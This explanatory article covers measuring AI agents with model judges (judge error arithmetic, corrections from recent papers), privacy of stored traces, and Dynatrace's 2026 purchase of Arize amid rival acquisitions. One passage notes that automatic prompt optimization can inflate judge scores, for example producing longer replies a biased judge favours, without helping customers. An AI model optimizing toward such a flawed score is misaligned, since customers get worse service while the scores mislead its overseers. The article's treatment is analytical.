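That is good advice, but small datasets often cannot support such fine comparisons. A score of 188 out of 200 has a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%, so the agent's true pass rate could be above or below a 95% threshold. If only 20 of the 200 entries concern refunds, a drop of 8.4 percentage points is fewer than two failures. A team that cares about refunds needs many more refund cases as well as a separate line for them in the results.

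After release, developers can run evaluations on live traffic. Code checks are cheap enough to run on every trace, but model judges are too expensive for that because each judgement is another model call. At the prices assumed above, a judge that reads 3,000 tokens and writes 100 costs 1.05 cents per trace, about three-quarters of the agent's own cost. At 100,000 requests a day, the agent would cost $1,365 a day, and judging every trace would add $1,050. Judging a 10% sample would reduce the added cost to $105.

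Arize's suggested sampling rates vary somewhat between its pages. *Filters, Scope, and Cadence* calls 1–10% a common setting for model judges in busy applications, while *Run online evals on traces* suggests 10–50% for high volumes and 1–5% for very high ones. These rates are reasonable for estimating how often common failures occur, but Arize recommends checking everything to catch rare ones. If one reply in 10,000 promises something illegal, an application with 100,000 replies a day produces about ten of them, and a 5% sample has only a 40% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

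Arize recommends running a new judge once on past traces before turning on continuous scoring. This is an easy way to catch a judge that labels everything "correct".

Developers then use the failures from live traffic to improve the agent. For order 1847, the developer would record the cause as an outdated document rather than "wrong answer", remove version 3 from the search index, and add the request to the dataset with a few variations in wording and purchase date. An experiment would show whether the change fixed these cases without breaking others. If several failures share a cause that no existing evaluation checks, the developer can write a new one.

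Developers can automate part of this work. Alyx can rewrite a prompt to meet a stated goal, and AX has a separate optimizer that generates variants of a prompt, scores them and keeps the best. Both can revise the judge's prompt as well as the agent's. Automatic optimization can raise scores without helping customers. If a judge gives longer replies higher scores, for example, an optimizer will tend to produce an agent that writes long replies, whether or not customers benefit from them.

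### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

Suppose the shop's agent sends 1,000 replies, 50 of them are wrong, and a model judge flags 80% of the wrong replies and 10% of the good ones.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reply | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good reply | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | **135** | **865** | **1,000** |

The judge flags 135 replies, or 13.5%, although only 5% are wrong. Only 40 of those flags, or 30%, are correct. Good replies outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so even a small error rate on the good replies produces many false alarms.

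If the developers know the judge's error rates, they can work backwards to the true failure rate. Let w be the share of replies that are wrong, c the share of wrong replies the judge catches, and a the share of good replies it flags by mistake. The share it flags in total is

f = cw + a(1 − w)

and solving for w gives

w = (f − a) / (c − a)

Here that is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 5%. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It estimates how many replies are wrong, but it can't show which of the 135 are wrong.

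The raw flag rate also understates changes in the true failure rate. If the true rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the flag rate rises only from 13.5% to 17%. Each extra percentage point of failures adds only 0.7 points to the flag rate, because the difference between c and a is 0.7.

The judge in the example would meet Arize's own standard. When Alyx adjusts a judge to match human labels, Arize has it stop once agreement reaches "the ideal 75-85% range". On a test set with equal numbers of good and wrong replies, this judge matches the human labels 85% of the time. On the shop's live traffic, it matches them on 895 of 1,000 replies, or 89.5%, but a judge that approved every reply would match them 95% of the time.

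Agreement is therefore a poor measure when failures are rare. Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment* gives better advice, which is to treat the judge as a classifier, report its errors on each class separately, and check that every important class has enough examples. It also recommends measuring how often human reviewers agree with each other on the same examples.

Arize recommends testing a judge on 20 to 200 examples with human labels. That is enough to expose a bad judge, but too few to reliably correct a good judge's estimate when the failure rate is low. Suppose the shop measures its judge's error rates on 100 good and 100 wrong replies. The corrected failure rate is then 5%, plus or minus 8.6 percentage points by the standard variance formula, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 14%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. If the true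 false-alarm rate is 10% but the shop measures 12% on its 100 good replies, the corrected failure rate comes out at 2.2%. If it measures 14%, the corrected rate falls below zero.

If the shop instead had people label 200 random replies and used no judge, it would estimate the failure rate at 5%, plus or minus 3 points. Human labels alone measure a low failure rate better, at least with this judge and this many labels.

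The judge is more useful for finding failures. The 135 flagged replies include 40 wrong ones, compared with about seven in a random sample of 135.

Arize suggests collecting examples for human labelling from the replies that the judge scored low. This is an efficient way to find false alarms, but it misses the ten wrong replies that the judge passed. If the test set contains only low-scoring replies, the judge will appear to catch every failure, so the set also needs some replies that the judge passed.

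### When correction fails

Two recent papers tested how well this correction works. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. They gave it 1,000 answers to score and used 200 human labels to estimate its error rates, then repeated this 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals that allowed for the judge's errors contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, as they should, while those based on its raw scores almost never did, except at a few levels of accuracy.

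They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and people's votes as the truth, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they examined. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. But they spanned 18 to 27 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish two similar versions of an agent.

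Lee and colleagues then asked when a judge combined with a set of human labels gives a more precise estimate of accuracy than the same number of human labels alone. The judge's advantage is greatest when about half the answers are correct, and disappears as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough. A mature customer-service agent that is right 95% of the time is in the range where judges help least with measurement.

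They propose giving more of the human labels to the class that contributes most to the uncertainty. For the shop, their rule would put about 164 of the 200 labels on good replies and 36 on wrong ones. That narrows the margin from 8.6 points to about 7, still more than twice the margin from labelling replies at random.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for everything it scores. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied what happens when this is false and the judge is used to compare two models. Fiedler had two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judge answers from two small ones, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. Both judges were much worse at spotting Gemma 3's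 wrong answers than Qwen's.

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead in biology (percentage points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

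The raw scores ranked the wrong model higher. Correcting them with shared error rates roughly doubled or tripled the error, and the confidence interval still excluded zero, so a developer would have been confident in the wrong result. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but the intervals were far too wide to be useful.

Only PPI++ got the direction right. It starts from the share of correct answers in a sample that people have labelled, and adjusts it by how much the judge's scores differ between that sample and the full test. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge PPI++ returns the share from the human-labelled sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same Rogan–Gladen formula that Lee and colleagues use and, according to Fiedler, finds PPI++ more precise. But PPI++ overstated Gemma 3's lead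 here, and it needs new human labels for every model compared.

The judges did better in mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judges' error rates did not clearly differ between the models. Qwen still led by about four points in the raw scores, with intervals that excluded zero. So the problem also affects judges that are not obviously bad.

Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J for each model compared. J is the share of correct answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus one. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. The judge in the shop example has a J of 0.7, while in biology the judges scored only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers. If J is low or differs much between the models, he advises weakening the claim rather than picking the estimator that gives the most attractive result.

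Fiedler tested two older models on exam questions, not two versions of an agent on customer requests, so his numbers do not carry over directly to Arize's customers. But the same mechanism applies, since a new prompt can make an agent's replies longer or more confident, which may change how often the judge is wrong about them. For this reason, Arize advises customers in its guide to check the judge again whenever they change the agent. A team that skips the check could release a worse agent because the judge scores it more leniently than the previous version.

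### Privacy and the cost of storing full prompts

Storing the text is cheap. The refund trace has about 3,800 tokens, or roughly 15 kilobytes at four characters per token. At 100,000 requests a day, that is 1.5 gigabytes, which would cost about 30 cents to take in at Dynatrace's list price, compared with $1,365 for the models.

Long agent runs take up far more space because every model call includes the history of the calls before it. If an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the last prompt has 50,000 tokens, but the 50 stored prompts together have

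1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens

or about 5 megabytes. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the total. Even so, taking in that trace would cost about a tenth of a cent, while the model would cost $3.80 just to read the prompts, before any discount for repeated text. Long storage and frequent searches add to the bill, but a company with a tight budget will usually save more by judging fewer traces than by storing fewer.

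Privacy is the better reason to store less. A customer who wants a refund may type in her address, her card number or an explanation that mentions her health. The trace may repeat that text in the root span and in the record of every later model call, along with whatever the agent retrieved from the order database. It can also contain passwords and access keys.

Arize tells developers to remove sensitive data inside their application before it sends any telemetry. OpenInference has settings that hide inputs, outputs or the text of messages. Developers can also replace account numbers with internal codes, and store a document's identifier and a short excerpt instead of the whole document.

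However, hiding text makes the evaluations less useful. If the shop hides all message text, it can still confirm that the identity check came before the refund, but no judge can evaluate whether the reply was true. Hiding only card numbers and addresses affects the evaluations much less, because a judge rarely needs them to decide whether a refund follows the policy.

A company that runs Phoenix itself sends Arize no traces or evaluation results, only usage data such as page views and clicks, which the company can switch off. However, if the judge is a model rented from another company, that company receives the text each time the judge scores a reply. Arize suggests that a judge from a different model family than the agent may share fewer of the agent's mistakes. If that judge also comes from a different provider, one more company receives the customers' messages.

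## Why monitoring companies were buying AI evaluation tools by mid-2026

In the fifteen months before Dynatrace agreed to buy Arize, larger companies bought or agreed to buy at least six other startups whose tools trace or evaluate AI applications. Cisco, which owns the monitoring company Splunk, was the only one of these buyers among Dynatrace's main rivals.

| Date | Startup | Buyer | Buyer's main business |
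|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Weights & Biases | CoreWeave | Cloud computing for AI |
| January 2026 | Langfuse | ClickHouse | Databases |
| March 2026 | Traceloop | ServiceNow | Software for managing IT and office work |
| March 2026 | Helicone | Mintlify | Software documentation |
| March 2026 | Promptfoo | OpenAI | AI models |
| April 2026 | Galileo | Cisco | Networking and, through Splunk, monitoring |

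Most of the buyers already handled another part of an AI application's work and wanted to sell evaluation as well. CoreWeave (2025) completed its purchase of Weights & Biases on 5 May 2025. The company explained in its *Letter to Shareholders* that this put tools for developing, evaluating and monitoring models on the same platform as the chips it rents out. OpenAI (2025) agreed to buy Neptune that December, but Neptune is in a neighbouring market, since researchers use it to track a model's training rather than to check what a finished application tells customers.

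Langfuse, which competes directly with Phoenix, already ran on ClickHouse's database when ClickHouse bought it (ClickHouse, 2026). A tool that records every prompt and reply must write a lot of data quickly and search it soon afterwards. In Orrick's *Open source LLM Observability Langfuse Acquired by ClickHouse Inc* (2026), Langfuse's chief executive, Marc Klingen, called observability and evaluation for language models "fundamentally a data problem". ClickHouse reported that developers installed Langfuse's recording library 23.1 million times a month and that 63 of the Fortune 500 used Langfuse. The install count has the same weakness as Phoenix's download count, but Phoenix clearly had a large competitor among free tools.

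ServiceNow bought Traceloop for its AI Control Tower, which companies use to keep track of their AI systems and set rules for them. Gazit (2026), a co-founder of Traceloop, wrote in *Traceloop is joining ServiceNow* that the Control Tower needed a way to see how well each system was doing its job. CTech's *ServiceNow buys Traceloop in $60-$80 million deal* gives that price as an estimate and reports that Traceloop had raised only $6.1 million and that its customers included Dynatrace. Dynatrace was therefore paying a startup for AI monitoring tools a few months before it bought Arize.

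OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo, which tests agents before release for security faults such as data leaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the agent will read). OpenAI planned to build these tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that run agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives the best available guide to the price, a July 2025 valuation of $86 million. Dynatrace would pay more than ten times that for Arize.

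### Cisco buys Galileo

On 9 April, Cisco announced a deal to buy Galileo, whose tools do much the same work as Arize AX. Cisco's Splunk could already monitor agents for delays, errors and cost, and Cisco wanted to add checks for hallucination and bias. The companies did not disclose the price, according to CRN's *Cisco To Snap Up AI Observability Startup Galileo Technologies*. Ashley (2026) argued in *Cisco To Acquire Galileo* that the deal increased the pressure on Datadog and Dynatrace.

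According to Lin's *Splunk Observability + Galileo*, Cisco's completed purchase of Galileo gave Splunk a library of ready-made evaluations and Luna-2, a family of small judging models that cost less to run than large ones. Splunk also gained guardrails, which check a prompt or reply and can block it in under 200 milliseconds, before it reaches the user.

The small models address the high cost of judging. In the earlier refund example, having a large model judge every trace cost about three-quarters as much as running the agent. A much cheaper judge would let the shop score every reply instead of a sample. But Lin goes too far in writing that continuous scoring "eliminates blind spots", because a judge that reads every reply still gets some of them wrong.

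Those mistakes matter more when the judge can block a reply. Out of 1,000 replies, the shop's imperfect judge wrongly flagged 95 good ones. If the shop used the judge only to find failures, a developer could discard these false alarms. As a guardrail, it would stop 95 customers from getting a correct answer. Guardrails therefore need a much lower false-alarm rate than evaluations run afterward, unless a wrong reply would do serious harm.

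### Harness and Datadog build their own

Harness, which makes software for building, testing and releasing programs, added agent evaluation without buying a startup. On 21 July 2026, it launched Agent DLC (DLC stands for "development lifecycle") (Harness, 2026). A developer writes test cases and sets a minimum score, and Harness can stop a release that scores below it. Harness can also send a small share of traffic to a new version of an agent before everyone gets it, as companies commonly do with ordinary software. Another part of the product, AgentTrace, records each run of an agent. Harness was still rolling these features out to customers when it announced them.

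Datadog also built its own product, LLM Observability, although it held a stake in Arize. NAND Research judges that Datadog monitors agents about as broadly as Dynatrace and Arize combined and has more large customers, but lacks Arize's depth in evaluation. It considers Splunk's evaluation tools newer and less specialised than Arize's, and New Relic's more limited. These are one analyst's opinions, given without test results, but they show that each of Dynatrace's large rivals had a product in this market by August.

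Constellation Research's *Dynatrace acquires Arize, accelerates AI observability efforts* (2026) reports that a digital insurer had used Dynatrace's AI monitoring to discover that an outdated model was using up its token budget. Another customer used it to trace data from the prompt to the response. Torsten Volk, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that the existing product covered "standard metrics" and did not examine what models wrote. The insurer would have needed another tool to find out whether the model's answers were right.

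Mike Ni, an analyst at Constellation Research, argues that the vendor with the record of an AI system's decisions also controls the process of improving the system. That fits Arize, whose customers would find their test sets and adjusted judges harder to move to another vendor than their traces. This gives a monitoring company another good commercial reason to want evaluation tools, whether or not customers benefit from buying monitoring and evaluation from one supplier.

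### DevCycle, Bindplane and Bluebox

Arize was Dynatrace's third purchase of 2026. In January it bought DevCycle, which makes feature flags. These are switches in a program that turn a change on or off for chosen users without a new release. With one, the shop could give 5% of its customers a new version of the chat assistant and switch them back within seconds if complaints rose. Alois Reitbauer, Dynatrace's chief technology strategist, described the company's direction to TechTarget as "active systems of control". An engineer who sees through monitoring that a change has caused trouble can use a feature flag to undo it. Harness uses the same kind of switch for prompts and models in Agent DLC.

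Bindplane, which Dynatrace bought in April, makes a telemetry pipeline, which is software that sits between the programs that emit telemetry and the place that stores it. According to Dynatrace (2026), Bindplane can remove or mask sensitive data in transit, discard unneeded records, and send the rest to any destination, including a competitor's product. Customers that discard records pay less to vendors that charge by the gigabyte, so Bindplane could reduce what some customers pay Dynatrace. But Dynatrace also expected Bindplane to make it easier for customers to bring in logs from more sources and leave older monitoring tools.

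Dynatrace paid $99.7 million for Bindplane, according to its quarterly filing, *Form 10-Q* (2026). That was about 7.7 times Bindplane's ARR of about $13 million. Dynatrace valued Bindplane's technology at $38.7 million and recorded $61.4 million as goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of identifiable assets. It attributed the goodwill mainly to Bindplane's skilled staff and the benefits it expected from combining the businesses.

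Dynatrace developed a fourth product, Bluebox, under its own name. Bluebox automates parts of ordinary software development for teams that rely heavily on AI. By early August it was in private preview, open only to selected customers. Mark Tomlinson, who runs performance and observability at the payments company FreedomPay, was considering Bluebox and liked the idea of adding Arize. He told TechTarget that companies would soon have millions of home-made agents and that "most of them are untested and will not scale". This is one customer's view, and he had not yet used the two products together.

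### Starboard and the August results

Dynatrace was also under pressure from its shareholder Starboard Value, an activist investor that buys shares in companies it considers undervalued and pushes their managers to make changes. On 1 July 2026, after talks with Starboard, Dynatrace appointed two new directors: George Riedel, a former chief executive of the messaging-security company Cloudmark, and Dan Streetman, who runs the cybersecurity company Tanium.

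Starboard's Peter Feld said the firm had invested because he expected Dynatrace to benefit as companies adopted AI. He wanted faster growth, higher margins and more money returned to shareholders. Dynatrace agreed to buy Arize six weeks later. The purchase is consistent with Feld's view of AI demand, but his public statement did not call for acquisitions, and Dynatrace cannot use cash it spends on a startup to buy back shares. There is no public evidence that Starboard asked for the deal or opposed it.

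On the day of the appointments, Dynatrace repeated its plan to reach what it calls the "Rule of 50" in fiscal 2029, meaning that its ARR growth rate and non-GAAP operating margin would add up to at least 50. In the quarter to June 2026 they were 17% and 29%, for a total of 46. Dynatrace expected Arize to add growth in its first year but lower the margin by almost as much, which would barely change the total. The acquisition would help Dynatrace reach the target only if the margin later recovered while the extra growth continued.

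Dynatrace published its results for that quarter on 5 August, eight days before the Arize agreement. Revenue rose 16% to $554.5 million, and adjusted (non-GAAP) earnings were 48 cents a share. Analysts had forecast $549.3 million and 45 cents on average, according to AP (2026). The share price jumped 12.5%, according to the headline of dpa-AFX's *Dynatrace Boosts FY26 Adj. EPS Outlook* (2026). GAAP net profit fell from $48.0 million to $36.7 million, mostly because Dynatrace's tax bill rose.

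The higher earnings forecast in that headline was due more to share buybacks than to business performance. Dynatrace (2026) raised its full-year forecast from about $1.94 a share to $1.98, but cut its forecast of total adjusted profit by $3 million. Earnings per share were forecast to be higher because Dynatrace expected to have about seven million fewer shares, after spending $275 million on its own stock in the quarter. At the end of June it still had $1,058 million in cash and could borrow another $399 million, so it could afford a large purchase.

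Rick McConnell, Dynatrace's chief executive, emphasised "41% organic net new ARR growth". This means that Dynatrace added 41% more ARR in the quarter than in the same quarter a year earlier, excluding Bindplane and currency changes. Total ARR grew much more slowly, by 17% to $2,136 million, or by about 16.5% without Bindplane's $13 million. The 41% increase is still a strong result, and it suggests that growth was speeding up before Arize contributed anything.

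Dynatrace nevertheless left its full-year forecast at 15.5% to 16.5% ARR growth, excluding currency changes, about the same as the 16% it had reported for fiscal 2026. Dynatrace had told shareholders that its growth would accelerate, so it had good reason to look for growth elsewhere.

Also on 5 August, Dynatrace announced that its finance chief, Jim Benson, would retire by 31 March 2027. It had begun looking for a successor, and Benson agreed to help with the handover. Dynatrace would therefore have to replace its finance chief while it absorbed Arize and showed investors whether the forecasts for the acquisition were right.

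### How strong the evidence of demand is

McConnell told investors that AI workloads need more observability, not less. The August results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Customers were using Dynatrace's log storage at a rate worth $200 million a year, nearly twice the rate of two quarters earlier. McConnell credited both cloud and AI projects for the growth in demand, but didn't say how much came from each. Some of those logs may have come from AI agents, and some from customers who moved ordinary logs from another vendor.

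The best independent figures come from a late 2025 survey of 400 IT professionals and application developers by Omdia, which has the same owner as TechTarget. Asked what they wanted from tools that monitor AI, 49% rated it important to be able to monitor AI "with the same observability platform used for infrastructure and applications". Only core monitoring of things such as accuracy, drift, delays and cost scored higher, at 53%.

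This weakly supports Dynatrace's argument. Even if the 400 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, so the order of the top two items could easily be due to chance. About half of them did not rate a shared platform as important. Those who did may have wanted the convenience without being willing to pay more for it or change vendors. A Datadog customer who wants everything in one place has little reason to choose Arize from Dynatrace over Datadog's own AI product.

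Dynatrace's own survey is weaker evidence for the purchase. Dynatrace (2026) published it on 25 August, twelve days after announcing the deal, and presented the results as the reason for the acquisition. The research company Y2 questioned 919 senior managers and supervisors between October 2025 and January 2026, all working in site reliability, platform engineering or IT operations at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The survey targeted the people Dynatrace already sells to, not the AI developers who choose tools such as Phoenix.

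Dynatrace says 67% of the site reliability engineers in this survey named monitoring AI models as their top use case. It also says 67% of them consider AI capabilities the most important feature of observability software. The figures may come from two questions that had the same result, or Dynatrace may have described one result in two ways. The difference matters because an engineer can want AI to help investigate server failures without running any AI application that needs evaluating.

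Dynatrace concludes from these answers that demand for AI evaluation is "outpacing the tools built to handle it", but the survey results don't establish this. 58% of site reliability engineers in the survey said they already used AI-powered tools to monitor the performance and accuracy of models, their most common use of such tools. Dynatrace didn't ask how many of them had looked for an evaluation tool and failed to find a suitable one, which would have tested for a shortage more directly.

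Dynatrace's other survey, of people leading work on AI agents, also had 919 respondents. The two reports may therefore draw on the same people, so treating them as independent evidence would be unwise.

Harness cites the research firm Gartner, which wrote in June 2026 that only 8% of organisations had agents in production. This is much lower than Dynatrace's 67%, but the two figures are compatible because they cover different groups and many AI models are not agents. Gartner's figure suggests that most of the demand for agent evaluation was still to come, and that the companies buying these tools in 2026 were paying more for expected customers than for existing ones.

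The market forecast depends even more on expectations. On 10 August, three days before the Arize announcement, McConnell told an investor conference that AI observability was a "$10 billion incremental sector" on top of an observability market of about $80 billion, and was growing by 40% or 50% a year. In the remarks NAND Research quotes, he named no research firm, gave no year for the $10 billion, and did not say which products it covered. The figure could include only evaluation and tracing tools, or also the extra logs and server monitoring that AI applications require.

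It matters which year the $10 billion refers to. If he meant 2030, growth of 40% to 50% a year implies a 2026 market of $2.0 billion to $2.6 billion, about as large as Dynatrace's own ARR. If he meant 2026, the same growth would take the market to between $38 billion and $51 billion by 2030. The first reading is more plausible, given that Arize, one of the better-known specialists, had only about 200 employees. Without a source or a definition, though, the figure is a sales claim and a poor basis for judging what Arize was worth.

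### Buying, building or staying independent

The technical case for combining evaluation and monitoring is stronger than the survey evidence. An agent can give a wrong answer because another service timed out, and an engineer who sees only the answer's score, or only the timeout, may not connect the two. Combining them could also reduce the cost of running many tools. McConnell described a customer with 16 observability tools, according to Constellation Research. But one customer is weak evidence about the average company, and a company can use fewer tools without buying its AI evaluation from the vendor that monitors its servers.

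Analysts have mostly supported consolidation. Stephen Elliot of the research firm IDC told TechTarget that testing and debugging may matter even more for agents than for ordinary software. That is reasonable, but Elliot had also provided a favourable quotation for Dynatrace's Bindplane announcement in April. NAND Research discloses that it does paid work for technology companies, possibly including those it discusses. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, but Elliot and NAND Research are less detached than a customer choosing between products.

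Dynatrace could have built its own evaluation tools. It spent $136 million on research and development in the quarter to June, so $915 million would have covered all of that spending for about 20 months. The basic parts are also widely available. ClickHouse kept Langfuse's core features under the MIT licence, which lets even competitors sell a hosted version, and OpenInference's licence is similarly permissive. Harness and Datadog, which are similar software companies, built their own tracing and evaluation tools.

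The best argument against Dynatrace building its own evaluation tools is the time it would have taken. Arize had worked on the problem for six years, and Dynatrace's rivals already had products on sale. A new team would have needed to learn which evaluations are useful on real traffic and win over developers who did not know Dynatrace. NAND Research considers Phoenix's users an advantage because Dynatrace usually sells through salespeople to large companies and has less contact with developers who try free tools first.

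Buying does not completely remove the delay. NAND points out that Datadog and Splunk could sell features that already worked inside their products, while Dynatrace would have to sell its plans for combining two products. Cisco faced the same task with Galileo but started four months earlier.

The case for building evaluation tools in-house is therefore stronger than one would guess from the number of acquisitions. A company that already has traces, customers and a few good AI engineers can build adequate tools fairly quickly, and most customers may need nothing more. Paying $915 million makes sense only if Arize's tools are clearly better than what Dynatrace could have built in a year or two, or if Arize's customers and developers bring Dynatrace business it would not otherwise have won.

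Many customers have good reason to prefer an independent evaluation tool. A company that monitors its servers with Datadog may still want Arize's evaluations, and before the sale it could buy them from a firm that did not also sell server monitoring. It might also want to keep its test cases and scores if it later changes monitoring vendors. NAND Research names Fiddler AI and LangSmith among the specialists still competing with Arize. LangSmith is not neutral between frameworks, because its owner also makes LangChain, a popular framework for building AI applications.

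Independence matters more when a testing tool's owner also sells the product being tested. A company might use Promptfoo to decide whether an OpenAI model or a competitor's is safer for its agent, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result. OpenAI promised to keep Promptfoo's open-source version going, so customers can inspect the tests and run them on their own machines. This is a useful safeguard, but OpenAI's staff will have a lot of influence over which tests the project adds next.

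Small independent vendors carry a different risk, which is that the team may leave and stop developing the product. In *Helicone Joins Mintlify*, Gottdank (2026) announced on 3 March that the Helicone team would move to Mintlify and that Helicone would go into maintenance mode. Customers would still get security updates, fixes and support for new models. Mintlify offered to help every customer move to another platform, which suggests that it did not want to run the product indefinitely. Teams that had chosen Helicone to avoid depending on a large vendor now had to move their records.

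Arize's customers faced a milder version of the same problem in August. Those who used Dynatrace could expect the two products to work more closely together, while those who used Datadog or Splunk would soon be buying their evaluation tools from a company that also wanted to take over their server monitoring. NAND Research expects companies to reconsider their 2026 choices within 18 to 24 months. If it is right, being able to export test cases, human labels and judge prompts in a form another tool can read should matter more to customers than which vendor is ahead this year.

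## The August 2026 agreement and what its price implies

On 13 August 2026, Dynatrace agreed to buy Arize for $915 million, about seven times the $131 million that investors had put into the company. About $815 million was cash, and the rest was Dynatrace equity for the Arize employees who joined Dynatrace. Dynatrace said the total was subject to "customary adjustments", which usually raise or lower the price to reflect the acquired company's cash, debt and unpaid bills on the day the deal closes.

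The purchase could not close until regulators finished their reviews and the two companies met the usual closing conditions. Dynatrace expected to complete it by the end of September or early in October. American law requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities of a deal this large and normally to wait 30 days before closing, so completion before mid-September was unlikely.

Both founders agreed to join Dynatrace. Lopatecki would continue to lead the Arize team and report directly to McConnell. The announcement gave no title for Dhinakaran. J.P. Morgan was Dynatrace's financial adviser, and Goodwin was its legal adviser. Arize hired the investment bank Qatalyst Partners and the law firm DLA Piper.

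### What "cash and stock" means here

The stock in the deal consisted of replacement equity awards for Arize employees. Arize's outside investors received no Dynatrace shares, so the deal gave them no stake in how the combined company performs. In many cash-and-stock deals, the seller's shareholders do receive shares in the buyer.

Startups commonly pay staff partly in shares or options that vest, meaning that staff earn them over several years. When a larger company buys the startup, it often replaces unvested awards with awards in its own shares. Suppose an Arize engineer had $600,000 of shares that would vest evenly over three years. She would receive Dynatrace awards worth the same amount and would lose $400,000 of them if she left after one year, which gives her a reason to stay. Divided among Arize's 200 or so employees, $100 million comes to $500,000 each, though senior staff probably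 received far more and junior staff far less.

The awards would barely dilute Dynatrace's shareholders. At about $50 a share, $100 million is about two million shares, or 0.7% of the 293.7 million that Dynatrace counted in the quarter to June. The company bought back 7.1 million shares in that quarter.

The replacement awards also make the price slightly ambiguous. Under U.S. accounting rules, the part of a replacement award that pays for work done after the purchase counts as employee pay rather than part of the price. The $815 million in cash is closer to what Dynatrace paid for the business as it stood in August, because some of the remaining $100 million is pay for future work.

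### Where the money would come from

Dynatrace planned to pay the $815 million from cash on hand, its existing credit facility, or both. Its June cash balance of $1,058 million would cover that and leave $243 million. Dynatrace also forecast adjusted free cash flow (roughly, the cash left after running costs and equipment) of $610 million to $615 million for fiscal 2027. It had already generated $309 million of this by June, so it expected only about $300 million from the other three quarters combined.

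Dynatrace said that the purchase would not materially affect its share buybacks. The company had $574 million left to spend under its $1 billion buyback programme. After paying for Arize, it would have about $545 million by March 2027, including the cash it expected to generate. Finishing the programme by then would have used all of that money and a little of the credit facility. Dynatrace could therefore buy Arize and continue its buybacks, but it would have had to borrow to keep spending $275 million a quarter on them, as it did in the June quarter.

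### The forecast for fiscal 2027

Dynatrace estimated that in fiscal 2027 Arize would add about 200 basis points to ARR growth and take about 175 basis points off the non-GAAP operating margin. The right-hand column below applies those changes to Dynatrace's 5 August forecasts.

| Fiscal 2027 | Forecast of 5 August | Implied with Arize |
|---|---|---|
| ARR growth, excluding currency changes | 15.5% to 16.5% | about 17.5% to 18.5% |
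| ARR on 31 March 2027 | $2,359 million to $2,379 million | about $2,400 million to $2,420 million |
| Non-GAAP operating margin | 29.5% to 29.75% | about 27.75% to 28% |

The operating margin was 29.3% in fiscal 2026 and would have risen slightly without Arize, but with the purchase it would fall by more than a percentage point. For later years, Dynatrace promised "incremental operating margin expansion from fiscal 2027 levels". Because that promise starts from the lower margin, Dynatrace could keep it by reaching 28.5% in fiscal 2028, still below the level before the purchase. It gave no date for reaching 29.5%.

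### Estimating Arize's ARR

The growth forecast allows a rough estimate of Arize's undisclosed ARR. Dynatrace measures fiscal 2027 growth against its ARR of 31 March 2026, which Dynatrace put at $2,054 million. That base contains nothing from Arize. Two extra percentage points of growth are therefore two percent of the base:

0.02 × $2,054 million ≈ $41 million

Dynatrace expected to gain $41 million in annual recurring revenue from Arize by 31 March 2027. The $915 million price is about 22 times that amount.

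The calculation assumes that Dynatrace counts an acquired company's ARR in its total growth, as it did with Bindplane's. Several other assumptions are less certain, and the table shows how much each could change the result.

| Assumption | Arize's ARR | Price / ARR |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast means exactly 2 points, all from Arize's own customers | $41 million | 22 |
| "Approximately 200" means 225 basis points | $46 million | 20 |
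| "Approximately 200" means 175 basis points | $36 million | 25 |
| A quarter of the gain comes from extra sales that the deal makes possible | $31 million | 30 |
| ARR on 13 August 2026, if it was growing 45% a year | $32 million | 28 |
| ARR on 13 August 2026, if it was doubling every year | $27 million | 34 |

The date of the ARR figure matters most. Arize's $41 million is a forecast for March 2027, seven and a half months after the agreement, and a fast-growing company would have had noticeably less ARR in August. Bindplane's ratio of 7.7 used ARR that Dynatrace had already counted, so a fair comparison uses the figures in the last two rows. On that basis, Dynatrace paid roughly four times as much for each dollar of Arize's ARR as for each dollar of Bindplane's.

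Two further uncertainties could make Arize look cheaper. Dynatrace's ARR excludes month-to-month agreements and charges for usage above a customer's plan. If many small teams pay Arize by the month, its actual sales are higher than $41 million a year. And if only the cash counts as the price, the ratio in the first row falls from 22 to 20.

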